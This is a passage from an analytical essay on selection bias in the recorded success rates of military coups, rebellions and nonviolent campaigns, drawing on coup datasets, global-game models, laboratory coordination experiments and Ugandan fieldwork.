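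Strategic selection predicts this pattern. Success rates in individual countries are also fairly uniform. Among eleven countries with many attempts in Powell and Thyne's list, all but Venezuela have rates between 33% (Iraq, 4 of 12) and 69% (Haiti), about the spread expected if every attempt were a coin toss. With so few attempts per country, though, large differences in the true odds could go unnoticed.

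The selection model in the 2024 draft provides less support than this comparison does. Its estimate of rho, 0.709, is large and in the expected direction. With attempts in 4% of country-years and half of them succeeding, a rho of 0.709 would mean that an attempt in a randomly chosen country-year had only about a 6% chance of success. But the p-value is 0.445, so an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 45% of the time if rho were zero. That implies a standard error of roughly 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the data barely constrain rho. Selection could be very strong or absent, and the result therefore doesn't support the draft's interpretation that selection may be weaker than expected.

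To separate the two equations, the draft lets the number of previous coups affect attempts but not outcomes. This assumption is doubtful, because an army that has taken power before has practice, and its earlier coups may have left it divided. In Powell's model with armoured vehicles, attempts were significantly more likely to succeed the more recent the last one was, though this result again rests on 49 attempts.

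The same draft proposes that plotters probably need at least a 50% chance of success before they act. It argues that one can treat the value of ruling a country and the cost of a failed coup as equal because both are too large and elusive to measure. But the difficulty of measuring them is no reason to assume they are equal. The threshold also depends on the value of waiting, as the examples of the comfortable general and the officer who expects arrest showed.

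Even if plotters stood to gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, a 49.9% success rate would be poor evidence for the proposal. Plotters who judged their odds accurately and all required at least a 50% chance would succeed more than half the time, as in the Beta(1, 4) population, where 60% succeeded. With 491 attempts, luck could easily move the observed rate about four percentage points either way, but is unlikely to move it ten. Failed attempts missing from the data make the problem worse, because the true rate is then below 49.9%.

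So at least one part of the proposal must be wrong. Many plotters may accept less than even odds or overrate their chances. Nearly all plotters may instead act as soon as their chances reach 50%, as in Capozza's account, but then hardly any attempts could begin with a sudden lucky opening. The draft allows for some exceptions, such as officers who act to save themselves, but these would have to be common enough to offset all the plotters whose chances were well above 50%.

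### Coups as a coordination problem

A plot's chance of success depends on how many soldiers join, and each soldier's decision depends on what he expects the others to do. The models so far leave this out by treating a plot as one person with a single chance of success. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses coup data to estimate a global game, which is a coordination game in which people join if they expect enough others to join, and each has slightly different information about how many are needed.

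In their model, a regime has a strength θ, and a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least θ. If θ is 0.3, at least 30% of them must join for the coup to succeed. A regime with a strength of zero or less falls whatever people do, and one with a strength above 1 can't fall. A participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, while someone who stays out gets nothing.

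If everybody knew that the regime's strength, θ, was 0.3, everyone might join or nobody might, since each person would do what they expected the others to do. To predict which will happen, the model gives each person a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. People join if their estimate is below some cutoff. Someone exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between joining and staying out, so they must put the chance of success at k/(b + k), the same threshold as for a lone plotter whose present position is worth nothing.

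When the private estimates become extremely accurate, the model gives a simple rule:

the regime falls if θ ≤ b/(b + k)

If the gain is three times the loss, plotters can overthrow any regime that needs up to 75% participation. If the gain and loss are equal, they can overthrow only regimes that need up to 50%. Laboratory experiments have given limited support to this type of prediction.

The odds of success therefore affect each soldier's decision to join, but not whether an attempt happens. The model assumes that an attempt occurs whenever the average benefit of a successful coup is positive, however strong the regime is. A larger benefit does raise the chance of success, because more people join. The model also treats the unmeasured influences on benefits and on strength as independent of each other.

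As a result, in the version with very accurate information, everyone joins if the regime is weak enough and nobody joins otherwise, so every failed attempt has no participants. These would not ordinarily be called coup attempts. The model's "attempts" are occasions on which people would like a coup. It leaves out their choice of whether to attempt one, and that choice is what makes the observed success rate hard to interpret.

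Baker and colleagues apply the model to the Cline Center's data for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years, 839 had coup activity, and 376 of these (44.8%) had a successful coup. They then simulate changes in a smaller sample that has complete data and includes 398 coup-years.

In the model, making every country more democratic by one standard deviation on a common scale reduces the number of coup-years by about 7%. Increasing coup-proofing by one standard deviation leaves the number at 398 but raises the number of successes from 173 to about 200. The total doesn't change because the model allows coup-proofing to affect only the regime's strength, which can't affect attempts, so this isn't a finding about coup-proofing.

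In a more informative additional test, Baker and colleagues let coup-proofing also affect the benefits of a coup, and therefore the number of attempts. The estimated effect was close to zero. Their measure covers institutional arrangements, so the result fits Powell's and De Bruin's findings that rival forces don't visibly reduce attempts. It doesn't contradict Powell's finding that higher military spending reduces them. The same doubt remains about whether endangered rulers are the ones who adopt such arrangements.

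The rise in successes is stranger, since it suggests that coup-proofing weakens regimes. Baker and colleagues think governments may adopt coup-proofing because they are already vulnerable. Fearon's argument about deterrence suggests another possibility. If coup-proofing deters weaker plotters, the remaining attempts will come from stronger ones and succeed more often. The rise would then reflect stronger plotters rather than weaker regimes, but the model could not show this because it cannot represent plotters who make no attempt when their odds are poor.

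The model has a similar limitation in explaining the long decline in coups. It attributes the fall in attempts to lower expected benefits, but it could hardly have produced any other explanation. Goemans and Marinov's finding that post-Cold War coup leaders usually gave way to elections makes lower benefits plausible, but stronger regimes that deterred plotters would have produced the same fall in attempts.

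### Plots that count as failed coups

Baker and colleagues need to know how many people joined each coup to estimate how good the participants' information is. No dataset records this, so they use the Cline Center's labels, treating "conspiracy" as a sign that fewer than 10% of potential participants joined and "popular" as a sign that more than 90% did.

| Strength of attack in the model | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
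| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak ("conspiracy") | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 254 | 305 | 54.6% |
| Strong ("popular") | 11 | 71 | 86.6% |
| All | 463 | 376 | 44.8% |

Baker and colleagues take the table as evidence that participation goes with success. The top row can't show this. A list of the variables in the Cline Center's data defines a conspiracy as one "thwarted prior to execution", and the Cline Center counts conspiracies separately from attempted coups. The 198 weak coups are therefore almost certainly plots that the authorities stopped before launch. They all failed because a plot that succeeds would have a different label. (One passage in the paper attributes the information on coup strength to Powell and Thyne's data, but their list excludes plots.)

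Without these plots, 376 of 641 coup-years (58.7%) had a success, compared with 53.6% of individual attempts in the Cline Center's latest count. The rate is probably higher mainly because the model's data combine all of a country's events in a year, so a failed attempt disappears if another succeeded that year. In the smaller sample used for the simulations, 98 of the 398 coup-years are conspiracies, and leaving them out raises the success rate from 43% to 58%.

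The same problem affects the 86.6% success rate for strong attacks, though less severely, because popular revolts are more likely to enter a coup dataset if they succeed.

The plots also affect the estimates of information. The model treats a foiled conspiracy as a coup that few people joined because most thought the regime was strong. But most potential participants probably never heard of the conspiracy, and the police may have arrested the plotters while they were still recruiting. The simulation of better information depends on even fewer cases. In it, the number of strong coups that fail drops from three to about one, and the total number of successes barely changes.

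A three-stage model could make better use of the 198 plots by separately estimating whether people plot, whether plotters launch a coup, and whether the coup succeeds. This would distinguish rulers who catch more plots from rulers who defeat more coups. But the first stage would need to include plots that the plotters dropped and the police never found, and the Cline Center has no list of those.

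## How well plotters judge their chances

Strategic selection can distort the success rate only to the extent that plotters can tell good odds from bad, as the earlier example of 1,000 plots showed. Very few plotters recorded their own estimates of their chances, so researchers can't directly compare forecasts with results. The evidence is indirect and comes from interviews, case histories and laboratory games.

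### A coup as a guess about other officers

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000. His main example is Ghana, which had ten coups and attempts (Anderson 2016).

Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a 2017 review by the historian Danny Orbach. They felt forced to choose the likely winner, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Singh rejects both Edward Luttwak's view of a coup as a kind of battle, which the more competent side wins, and others' view of it as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

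Singh describes a coup as a coordination game in which each officer wants to join the side that most others will join. Plotters win by making their success look certain. Taking the radio station helps, but they then need to announce that they have already won and that the important commanders are with them, whether or not this is true. Speeches about their grievances are a waste of time. According to the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh argues that Hugo Chávez's attempt in Venezuela had widespread support but failed because its leaders sent a garbled message.

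Plotters can count tanks, but if Singh is right, they can't know some of what will decide the outcome, because the commanders who matter are each waiting to see what the others do. Sounding them out in private helps less than it seems to. Suppose a plotter needs ten of 20 commanders, and each seems 60% likely to join. If they decide independently, he has an 87% chance of getting at least ten. If they all listen to the same broadcast and move together, he has a 60% chance. A plotter who wrongly assumes they will decide independently will overrate his chances, even if he has judged each commander correctly.

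The leaders of the Moscow coup in August 1991 probably underestimated their chances. Singh argues that they had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that the plotters were decrepit and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled the attack on the parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

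Singh finds a strong correlation between success and the ability to project control, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because plotters who are already winning can usually project control easily. Rabinowitz makes a similar objection, that plotters may get their message across because the army already regards the government as illegitimate. She also points to Ghana's 1967 coup attempt, in which the plotters controlled the messaging but mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over the state broadcaster but lost. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

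The interviews also have a weakness, because an officer who backed the losing side has good reason to say years later that he was only looking after his men. Still, Singh spoke to people from both sides of successful and failed coups, so his account is less likely to reflect only the winners' version of events.

### Why junior officers try

Singh finds that a coup's chance of success rises with the rank of its leaders, whom he divides into the elite command, the middle ranks and the lower ranks. Generals do best because they can use their connections and influence to convince other commanders that the outcome is settled. Junior officers have fewer such connections, and their coups are more likely to end in bloodshed. However, the 1991 Soviet coup failed even though the top of the military supported it.

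Plotters know their own rank, so junior officers might wait for unusually good opportunities to make up for their weaker position. If they did, and required the same minimum odds as generals, they would make far fewer attempts, but their success rate would be only slightly lower. A large gap in success rates between the ranks therefore suggests that junior officers accept worse odds or overrate their chances.

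Captains may have good reason to accept worse odds than generals. Suppose that both groups judge their chances correctly, and that the generals are like the well-paid officers in the earlier example, whose threshold was 70% and who succeeded in 76% of their attempts. The captains face the same prize and punishment but have the worse Beta(1, 9) opportunities, and they are so unhappy with their position that s is −30. Their threshold is 35%, and they succeed in 42% of their attempts. They act on about 2% of their opportunities, while the generals act on under 1%.

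Armies also have far more captains than generals, so coup attempts by junior officers can be frequent even if very few junior officers take part in one.

Plotters may also misjudge their chances. Junior officers led a successful coup in Turkey in 1960, which Esen, following Singh, describes in *Civil Military Relations in Turkey* as a template for later plotters. Colonel Talat Aydemir led officers from the middle ranks in further attempts in 1962 and 1963. The government let him off after the first and executed him after the second. Other officers abandoned an attempt in March 1971.

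Plotters who learn from famous coups face the same selection problem as researchers, because small failures are soon forgotten. If junior officers estimate their chances from the coup attempts they have heard of, they will be too optimistic, and probably more so than generals, because failed attempts by junior officers are the most obscure.

Some middle-ranking plotters seem to have judged their odds well. In Japan in the early 1930s, a group of officers called the Cherry Blossom Society twice planned a coup, and meant to massacre the country's political leaders with naval bombers and poison gas. Orbach writes that they backed off both times when it became clear that senior generals had withdrawn their support or were about to resist. Neither plan counts as an attempt under Powell and Thyne's rules, so the success rate leaves out cases of good judgement like these.

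### Acting under threat

A failed coup doesn't show that its leader misjudged the odds. He may have known that they were poor and thought waiting was worse.

In January 1971, Idi Amin had to choose between attempting a coup and waiting, at the risk of arrest. President Obote had demanded that Amin account for missing army funds, then left for a Commonwealth summit in Singapore, from where he reportedly sent orders for Amin's arrest. Amin's soldiers took control of the capital on 25 January. The threat lowered the chance of success Amin would accept, but Obote's absence also improved his chances, so the case doesn't show how poor they would have had to be for him to wait.

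Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant in Ghana's air force, had even less to lose. He led a failed mutiny in May 1979 and was facing a possible death sentence when, on 4 June, soldiers freed him and overthrew General Fred Akuffo's government. Someone in Rawlings's position will accept almost any chance of success, and his coup is now one of the best-known successful coups by junior officers.

Threats can also make the odds worse. The Turkish plotters of 2016 reportedly expected to lose their posts at a promotions council in August. They had planned to strike at three in the morning, but brought the coup forward to the previous evening after an informer alerted the intelligence service. The streets were busy and most people were awake when they moved. The original plan might also have failed, but the plotters ended up acting at different odds from those they had accepted when planning the coup.

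If a government responds to a failed coup by killing soldiers who took no part, others who fear they are next may also launch a counter-coup, according to the encyclopaedia article *Coup d'état*.

Attempts made under threat lower the success rate even when the plotters judge their chances correctly, as in the earlier example of officers who feared a purge. Nobody knows what share of recorded attempts were made under threat, because coup datasets don't record what the plotters feared.

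### Tokyo, February 1936

The February 26 Incident in Japan is a well-documented failure. Junior officers, mostly lieutenants and captains, led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several senior political and military figures, and occupied large parts of the government district. They had little time to act, because the army was about to send their division to Manchuria.

| What the leaders expected or hoped for | What happened |
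| --- | --- |
| The prime minister, Keisuke Okada, would be among the dead | Soldiers shot his brother-in-law by mistake, and Okada escaped |
| The emperor would accept "patriotic" advisers once they had removed the "traitorous" ones | He ordered the army to put the coup down, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals didn't act |
| Sympathetic generals would take up their cause | The generals wavered, then withdrew their support |
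| Their own troops would stand by them | The soldiers deserted once the whole army turned against the coup |

The authorities executed 19 people for their part in it.

The officers had some grounds for their expectations. On the first day the army's leaders seemed divided, and Orbach judges that the coup's supporters among them were better placed than its opponents. Some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. The emperor usually stayed out of day-to-day politics, so the rebels might reasonably have expected him to do so again.

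The plotters' main error was misjudging one man, and they couldn't safely ask him what he would do. Suppose they had thought he was 70% likely to stay silent. His order wouldn't prove that estimate wrong, because events with a 70% chance of happening still fail to happen three times in ten. To find out whether coup leaders are overconfident, researchers would need forecasts from many leaders, including those who succeeded.

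The officers' behaviour after the first wave of killings is better evidence of poor judgement. They became timid, almost paralysed, whenever they met senior officers. They seem to have planned how to start the coup in much more detail than how to win over the rest of the army, which Singh thinks decides the outcome. Orbach thinks the case also counts against Singh, who gives little weight to ideology. Officers abandoned the rebels because they regarded the emperor's word as final, and they could also infer from it what everyone else would do.

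The conspirators who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 similarly misjudged other units. They told commanders that the whole army had joined them, which influenced many officers in the early afternoon. But they failed to take the radio stations, and even some of their supporters deserted after Joseph Goebbels broadcast that Hitler was alive. Unlike the Tokyo officers, some of these plotters had expected to fail, so an observer could easily mistake their gamble for overconfidence.

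### Regime change in the laboratory

Economists can observe people's judgement more directly by paying them to play a game. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, used a game modelled on a currency crisis, in which a central bank must devalue if enough traders sell. An attack on a regime has the same structure if the regime falls when enough people join. The instructions didn't mention currencies or regimes, and players chose between A and B.

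An earlier version of the study, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the experiment, in which 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of 15. In each situation the computer drew a number Y between 10 and 90. Option A gave a safe 20 or 50 points. Option B, the attack, gave Y points if enough players chose it and nothing otherwise. The attack needed fewer players when Y was higher. In the harder version, for example, an attack at Y = 50 needed eight of the 15 players. In some sessions everyone saw Y exactly, while in others each player got a private hint that could be up to 10 points too high or too low.

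A player who wants to maximise his average winnings should give up a safe 20 points for a possible 40 only if he thinks the chance of success is at least 50%. The same threshold rule applies to a lone plotter.

More than 90% of the players used a cut-off, attacking when the number was high enough and otherwise playing safe. The averages below come from Heinemann's slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*. A cut-off below the predicted one means that players were bolder than the theory of global games predicts.

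| Safe payment | Attackers needed at Y = 50 | Private hints: predicted cut-off | Private hints: observed | Exact number: predicted cut-off | Exact number: observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 of 15 | 32.4 | 29.7 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 8 of 15 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 44.0 | 37.6 |
| 50 | 5 of 15 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 8 of 15 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 53.2 |

(The slides' summary prints 54.04 for the private-hint average in the last row, but the ten session estimates average 57.04.)

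Players with private hints were up to 9 points bolder than predicted, and those who saw the exact number were 6 to 11 points bolder. As predicted, players attacked less readily when the safe payment was higher or when success required more people. This is decent evidence that ordinary people select their opportunities roughly as the threshold model assumes.

The players also became good at predicting each other. In one session with private hints, attacks always failed when Y was below 45.4 and always succeeded when it was above 47.7, so the outcome was uncertain only between those values. But unlike people plotting a coup, these players could practise 80 times. They made ten decisions in every round and learned after each round how many others had attacked.

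### First attempts and unequal players

A coup leader is more like a player in the first round. Helland, Iachan and colleagues focused on that round in *Information quality and regime change* (2021). They divided 160 students in Norway into 16 groups of ten. The safe payment was 20 points, and the rules were otherwise much the same. Half the groups got hints accurate to within 10 points, and the other half to within 20.

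In theory, vaguer hints should have made players slightly bolder, lowering the cut-off from 41.4 to 37.8. A successful attack in this game pays more when Y is higher, while a failed one always costs the same, so uncertainty about Y makes attacking more attractive. But the players were more cautious with vaguer hints, with an average cut-off of 42.8, compared with 37.1 with better hints. They were therefore about 4 points too bold with the better hints and about 5 points too cautious with the vaguer ones. The evidence for the difference is moderate (p = 0.08), but Szkup and Trevino found a similar reversal in a two-player game.

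Plotters work in secret, so they have only vague information. If vague information makes people cautious, plotters will launch fewer hopeless attempts than in the earlier example of random errors, but they will also pass up some good opportunities.

The groups varied a great deal before they had any feedback. With the better hints, one group's average cut-off was 22.8 and another's was 44.8. At Y = 25 an attack needed all ten members, so the first group was willing to attack when nearly everyone had to join.

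Helland and colleagues attribute their results to limited reasoning. A player may assume that everyone else will attack, or may think one step further and respond to players who assume that. An estimated 78% of players fall into these two groups. But the model also requires players to dislike risk, and it has them making errors 94% of the time, though even then they are more likely to choose the better-paying option. The model shows only that limited reasoning could have produced the pattern.

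Soldiers also differ in how much they depend on others, unlike the players in these games. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, Heinemann (2024) found that the theory poorly predicted choices in groups with unequal players. *Deriving the Global Game Selection in Games with many Actions* (Heinemann 2015) gives results from what appears to be an early form of the experiment, with four sessions of 12 players. Each player could take 34 points for certain or join a venture that paid more as more players joined. Three players in each group could profit with only two or three participants, while another three needed nearly everyone to join. Players got no feedback between games.

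In one game, the theory predicted that nobody would join, but 10 of the 48 players did. With 3 points added to every payoff from joining, the theory predicted that all 48 would join, but only 26 did. Nine of the 12 players who needed the least help had already joined in the first version, while only three of the 12 who needed the most help joined in the second version.

Heinemann found that a cruder rule described players' behavior better than the theory did. Players acted roughly as if every possible number of other participants were equally likely, without working out what each of the others would want to do. When all players are alike, this rule gives the same answer as the theory, which may be why the theory did well in the earlier experiments. The global game that Baker and colleagues fitted to coup data also assumes that all participants are alike, but in an army, a general might succeed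 with three allies while a sergeant needs half the garrison.

### From students to officers

The most obvious difference between a student in the experiment and an officer plotting a coup is how much each stands to lose. In most of the Frankfurt sessions, a player who attacked and failed gave up a safe payment of 20 points, worth about five euro cents. Heinemann and colleagues also ran two sessions that paid one euro per point for one randomly chosen situation from each stage. With a safe payment of 20 points, the cut-off rose from about 42 to 56 for players with private hints, and from about 38 to 47 for those who saw the exact number. These players were more cautious than the theory predicted, whereas players with small stakes had matched the prediction or been bolder.

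There was only one group of 15 in each condition, but the result suggests that people don't become reckless when more is at stake. It can't show how plotters weigh the chance of taking power against the risk of execution, because no experiment can impose a loss like that, and the students could never leave with less money than they brought.

The games also remove most of what makes a coup hard to judge. Players knew the rules, the payoffs and exactly how many attackers each number required. Plotters have to guess all of these, as well as which other officers are deciding at the same moment. The games therefore probably overstate how well anyone can assess a regime's strength. But they probably understate how well a general can predict his fellow generals, because officers may have known their colleagues for 20 years, while the students couldn't talk to one another.

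Finally, experimenters require every participant to play, whereas coup leaders decide for themselves whether to act. Even if the average officer would be as cautious as the students who played for euros, officers who launch coups could still be far too bold on average.

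## Uprisings that failed before anyone recorded them

Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in January 1986 after a guerrilla war that began with 26 men. Over the next two decades, 16 new rebel groups formed to take over the government, and none succeeded. Most of the former leaders who later gave interviews said they had thought they could win. Larson and Lewis (2014), in *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?*, report that most of them cited Museveni's own victory as a reason for their confidence.

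These leaders all knew about the rebellion that had won, but they would have struggled to learn about those that had failed. Researchers have the same difficulty, and it is probably worse for uprisings than for coups. A coup attempt usually takes place in the capital, close to reporters, and Powell and Thyne count it however few soldiers take part. A rebellion may start in a remote district with a handful of people who haven't yet named their group, and most datasets will include it only if it grows.

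### How large an uprising must be to count

The Correlates of War project, a long-running dataset of wars, includes only those with about 1,000 or more battle deaths in a year. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the Peace Research Institute Oslo maintain a more detailed list, UCDP/PRIO, with a threshold of 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. The main dataset on protest campaigns, Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), generally includes only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants and a "maximalist" goal, such as overthrowing a regime, expelling an occupier or seceding, though a few have other goals.

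Datasets that include only conflicts with at least 25 deaths leave out failures far more often than successes. If the army destroys a rebel group in its first month, the fighting will usually have killed fewer than 25 people, so the group never enters the data. If a group goes on to win, the fighting will almost always have killed at least that many.

In *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), Janet Lewis reviewed ten leading journals and found 189 statistical articles on civil conflict published from 2003 to 2019. Of these, 147 relied on one of four datasets, none of which is designed to capture the early stages of a rebellion. Even groups that qualify for a dataset may enter it late. The Lord's Resistance Army formed in 1988, but Correlates of War dates the conflict from 1993.

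### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

Uganda has an amnesty for rebels who renounce violence, so former rebels can talk fairly freely. Lewis did about 14 months of fieldwork there between 2009 and 2011 and used documents from the Amnesty Commission. Her poster *Initiating Insurgency* also mentions more than 230 interviews with former rebels, intelligence officers, officials and villagers, and a complete set of Ugandan newspaper articles on armed conflict from 1986 to 2002. She counted a group if it had a command structure and had committed or planned at least one act of violence against the state.

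She called a group viable if it kept a base in Uganda with at least 100 troops for at least three months. Only four of the 16 did so: the LRA, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army (UPA) and the Allied Democratic Forces. The other 12 never held a base in the country for more than a month or two. (The poster prints these two numbers the other way round.)

| List | Ugandan groups formed since 1986 | Viable | Share viable | Took power |
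| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlates of War | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| UCDP/PRIO | 7 | 4, if it includes all the viable groups | 57% | 0 |
| Lewis | 16 | 4 | 25% | 0 |

Someone using UCDP/PRIO would conclude that a new Ugandan rebel group had a better than even chance of becoming a serious threat. Adding the nine groups missing from that dataset lowers the estimate to one in four.

No group on any list took power, but the groups missing from shorter lists still matter for estimating a rebel's chances. If each group had a 35% chance of winning, seven groups would all fail about 5% of the time. With 16 groups, a chance of only 17% each would give the same result. The longer list is therefore much stronger evidence against the optimism that Museveni's example encouraged. That list starts from his victory, so it leaves out the one rebellion that worked. Adding only his would be misleading,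 because a fair count would also have to include every other group that fought in the early 1980s.

Uganda doesn't seem to be unusual. Lewis later collected data on 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, and only 32% appear in UCDP/PRIO, according to a review by Haakon Gjerløw of the Peace Research Institute Oslo. If none of the missing groups won, the true success rate in the region is about a third of what UCDP/PRIO would show. It may be lower still, since Lewis could not find groups that left no documents and that nobody remembered or wanted to discuss.

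### Why most of the groups collapsed

Lewis argues that informers are the greatest danger to a new rebel group. The group has few people and fewer weapons, so even a weak state can destroy it once the army learns where it is. Local villagers often know its location, and the army can find the group if even a few of them inform.

Larson and Lewis model villagers' decision whether to inform on rebels as a game on a network of relatives who trust each other's gossip. Villagers who never hear the rebels' message from somebody they trust will inform. Those who do hear it may keep quiet, partly because relatives could punish an informer later, but relatives can do so only if news of the betrayal reaches them. Secrecy is therefore easiest to maintain where short chains of kinship connect a whole area, and hardest where families form separate clusters.

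In much of rural Africa, people marry outside their clan but within their ethnic group, so an area with one ethnic group tends to have the first kind of network. Larson and Lewis compare two groups that formed in eastern Uganda in 1987. The UPA started in Teso, where nearly everyone was Iteso. When soldiers asked villagers about the rebels, the villagers kept answering "mam ajeni", or "I don't know". The government took months to find the UPA's first base, and the group eventually had well over 1,000 men.

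Fight Obote Back Again (FOBA) started nearby in Bukedi, where several peoples spoke very different languages and rarely intermarried. Its members had to go from village to village to explain themselves. People leaked the times and places of their meetings, and the army drove the group out whenever it tried to set up a base in Uganda. It ended up operating from Kenya, about five kilometres over the border.

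Villagers' memories fit this account. In Teso, 28 of 34 people interviewed had first heard about the rebels from someone else in their village, compared with 16 of 31 in Bukedi. Across all 16 rebel groups, in areas where the rebels became viable, two randomly chosen residents had a 20% chance of belonging to different ethnic groups, compared with 47% in areas where they didn't.

But the rebels' weakness may also have caused some of the leaks. One local leader in Bukedi said FOBA had "looked like a joke", and people have little reason to protect rebels who seem certain to lose. The interviews also took place more than 20 years later, when everyone knew which group had lasted.

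At its height, FOBA probably had 300 to 500 fighters, and it killed several local officials, but it is missing from the standard conflict datasets. A coup attempt by 300 soldiers would very likely appear in Powell and Thyne's coup dataset.

### Failed campaigns missing from NAVCO

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, concluded that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. It used an early version of the NAVCO dataset, with 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Critics think the data leave out many small nonviolent campaigns that failed.

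*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) traces the problem partly to the sources of the cases. One of the main sources for nonviolent campaigns was a study of countries that had moved from autocracy to democracy, so it mostly covered successes. Another covered "major examples" of civil resistance, using English-language material available in British libraries. Chenoweth and Stephan then checked their list against other sources and with about a dozen experts, but experts may not have heard of small failures either.

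The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq named 13 South American campaigns that he thought NAVCO should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Among the 134 campaigns in the book's most detailed analyses, 29 of 50 nonviolent campaigns succeeded (58%), compared with 23 of 84 violent ones (27%). Adding Lehoucq's 11 nonviolent campaigns, which come from just one continent, would reduce the nonviolent success rate to 52%.

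Chenoweth replied in 2016 that first versions of datasets commonly miss some cases, but that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including them. Chenoweth and Stephan had already raised the problem in their book. They tested an extreme scenario in which half of the violent campaigns were counted as failed nonviolent ones, and violent campaigns still didn't succeed more often.

That reply is fairly strong for the raw success rates. In the sample of 134, the nonviolent rate would fall to the violent rate only if 56 nonviolent failures were missing, which is more than the total number of nonviolent campaigns in the sample.

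The book's statistical models, which adjust for other differences between campaigns, are more fragile. Dworschak added imaginary failed nonviolent campaigns to one of them, and a single extra failure was usually enough to make the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant. The p-value only had to rise a little for this to happen, because it was already about 0.07 and Dworschak's cut-off was 0.1.

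That model also adjusts for the number of participants. If nonviolence works by attracting large crowds, the adjustment hides part of its effect. Without the adjustment, the advantage usually remains after 7 or 17 failures are added, depending on the model. But leaving out crowd size may exaggerate the effect, since a movement may be able to stay peaceful because it is already large. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein 2026) also finds that the advantage is not robust, but because of modelling and reporting rather than missing campaigns.

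Dworschak assumes that violent failures are easier to notice than peaceful ones. This is plausible for bombings in a capital, but Lewis's work suggests that small rural rebellions also go unrecorded. If NAVCO's violent campaigns were as incomplete as UCDP/PRIO is for central and eastern Africa, and all the missing ones had failed, the violent success rate would fall from 27% to about 9%. Closing the gap between the violent and nonviolent rates would then take around 280 missing nonviolent failures. Missing cases almost certainly make both success rates too high, but nobody knows which one they distort more.

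Newer data fill only part of the gap. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) lists 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018, including campaigns for reform as well as regime change. An episode must still last more than a week and involve at least 1,000 people, so a march of 400 students that the police break up in an afternoon doesn't count. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which Chenoweth runs with Jeremy Pressman, records protests of any size, even by one person. But it covers only the United States and lists individual events rather than campaigns to overthrow a government.

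Better recording of failures could also make success rates appear to fall over time. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, find that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often since 2001. Some of that decline may be real, but social media have also made failed protests easier to notice.

### Why uprisings take people by surprise

The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1989 and 1991 that people under a repressive government often hide their opposition to it, which he called preference falsification. Someone who hates the regime may still hang its flag in the window. When their neighbours do the same, nobody can tell how many others would join a revolt.

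In Kuran's model, each person will protest openly once a large enough share of the public is already doing so. He called this share a threshold, but it is a share of people rather than a chance of success, so "joining point" is clearer here. One of his examples has ten people with these joining points:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%

Suppose the public is ten people. The first protests whatever happens, but nobody else will join until 20% are protesting, so the protest stops at 10%. Now suppose the second person has a bad day at a government office and becomes willing to join once 10% are protesting. She joins, which raises the total to 20%. That brings in the third person, who brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

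Before she moves, the two societies look the same, each with one dissident and nine apparently loyal citizens. The dissident can't tell which one he lives in, and the secret police don't know either.

Kuran used hidden opposition to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5% said they had expected it. People usually exaggerate how much they foresaw, so the real surprise may have been even greater. The theory is hard to test in advance because hidden opposition is by definition invisible before a revolution, yet can be used to explain any revolution afterward.

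The model also shows how much a size rule can distort a success rate. A dataset limited to protests joined by at least a fifth of the public would include the second protest but not the first. If nine people out of ten are enough to bring down the government, the success rate in that dataset would be 100%.

### Whether rebels wait for good odds

If Kuran is right, strategic selection should be weaker for mass uprisings than for coups. A coup plotter can sound out a few commanders and drop the plan if they refuse. Someone who calls a demonstration can't sound out a million people, so they can hardly tell a good opportunity from a bad one. This is only a difference of degree, because officers hide their views too.

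Weaker selection doesn't make the observed success rate more trustworthy. In the Beta(1, 9) population from earlier, the average opportunity has a 10% chance of success, and coup plotters who wait for at least a 40% chance succeed in 46% of their attempts. If the organisers of uprisings have the same opportunities but can't tell them apart, only 10% of their uprisings will succeed. A dataset that records all the successes but only 13% of the failures will also show a success rate of 46%. That figure is about right for a coup plotter who is as choosy as the others, but somebody starting an uprising has only a 10% chance.

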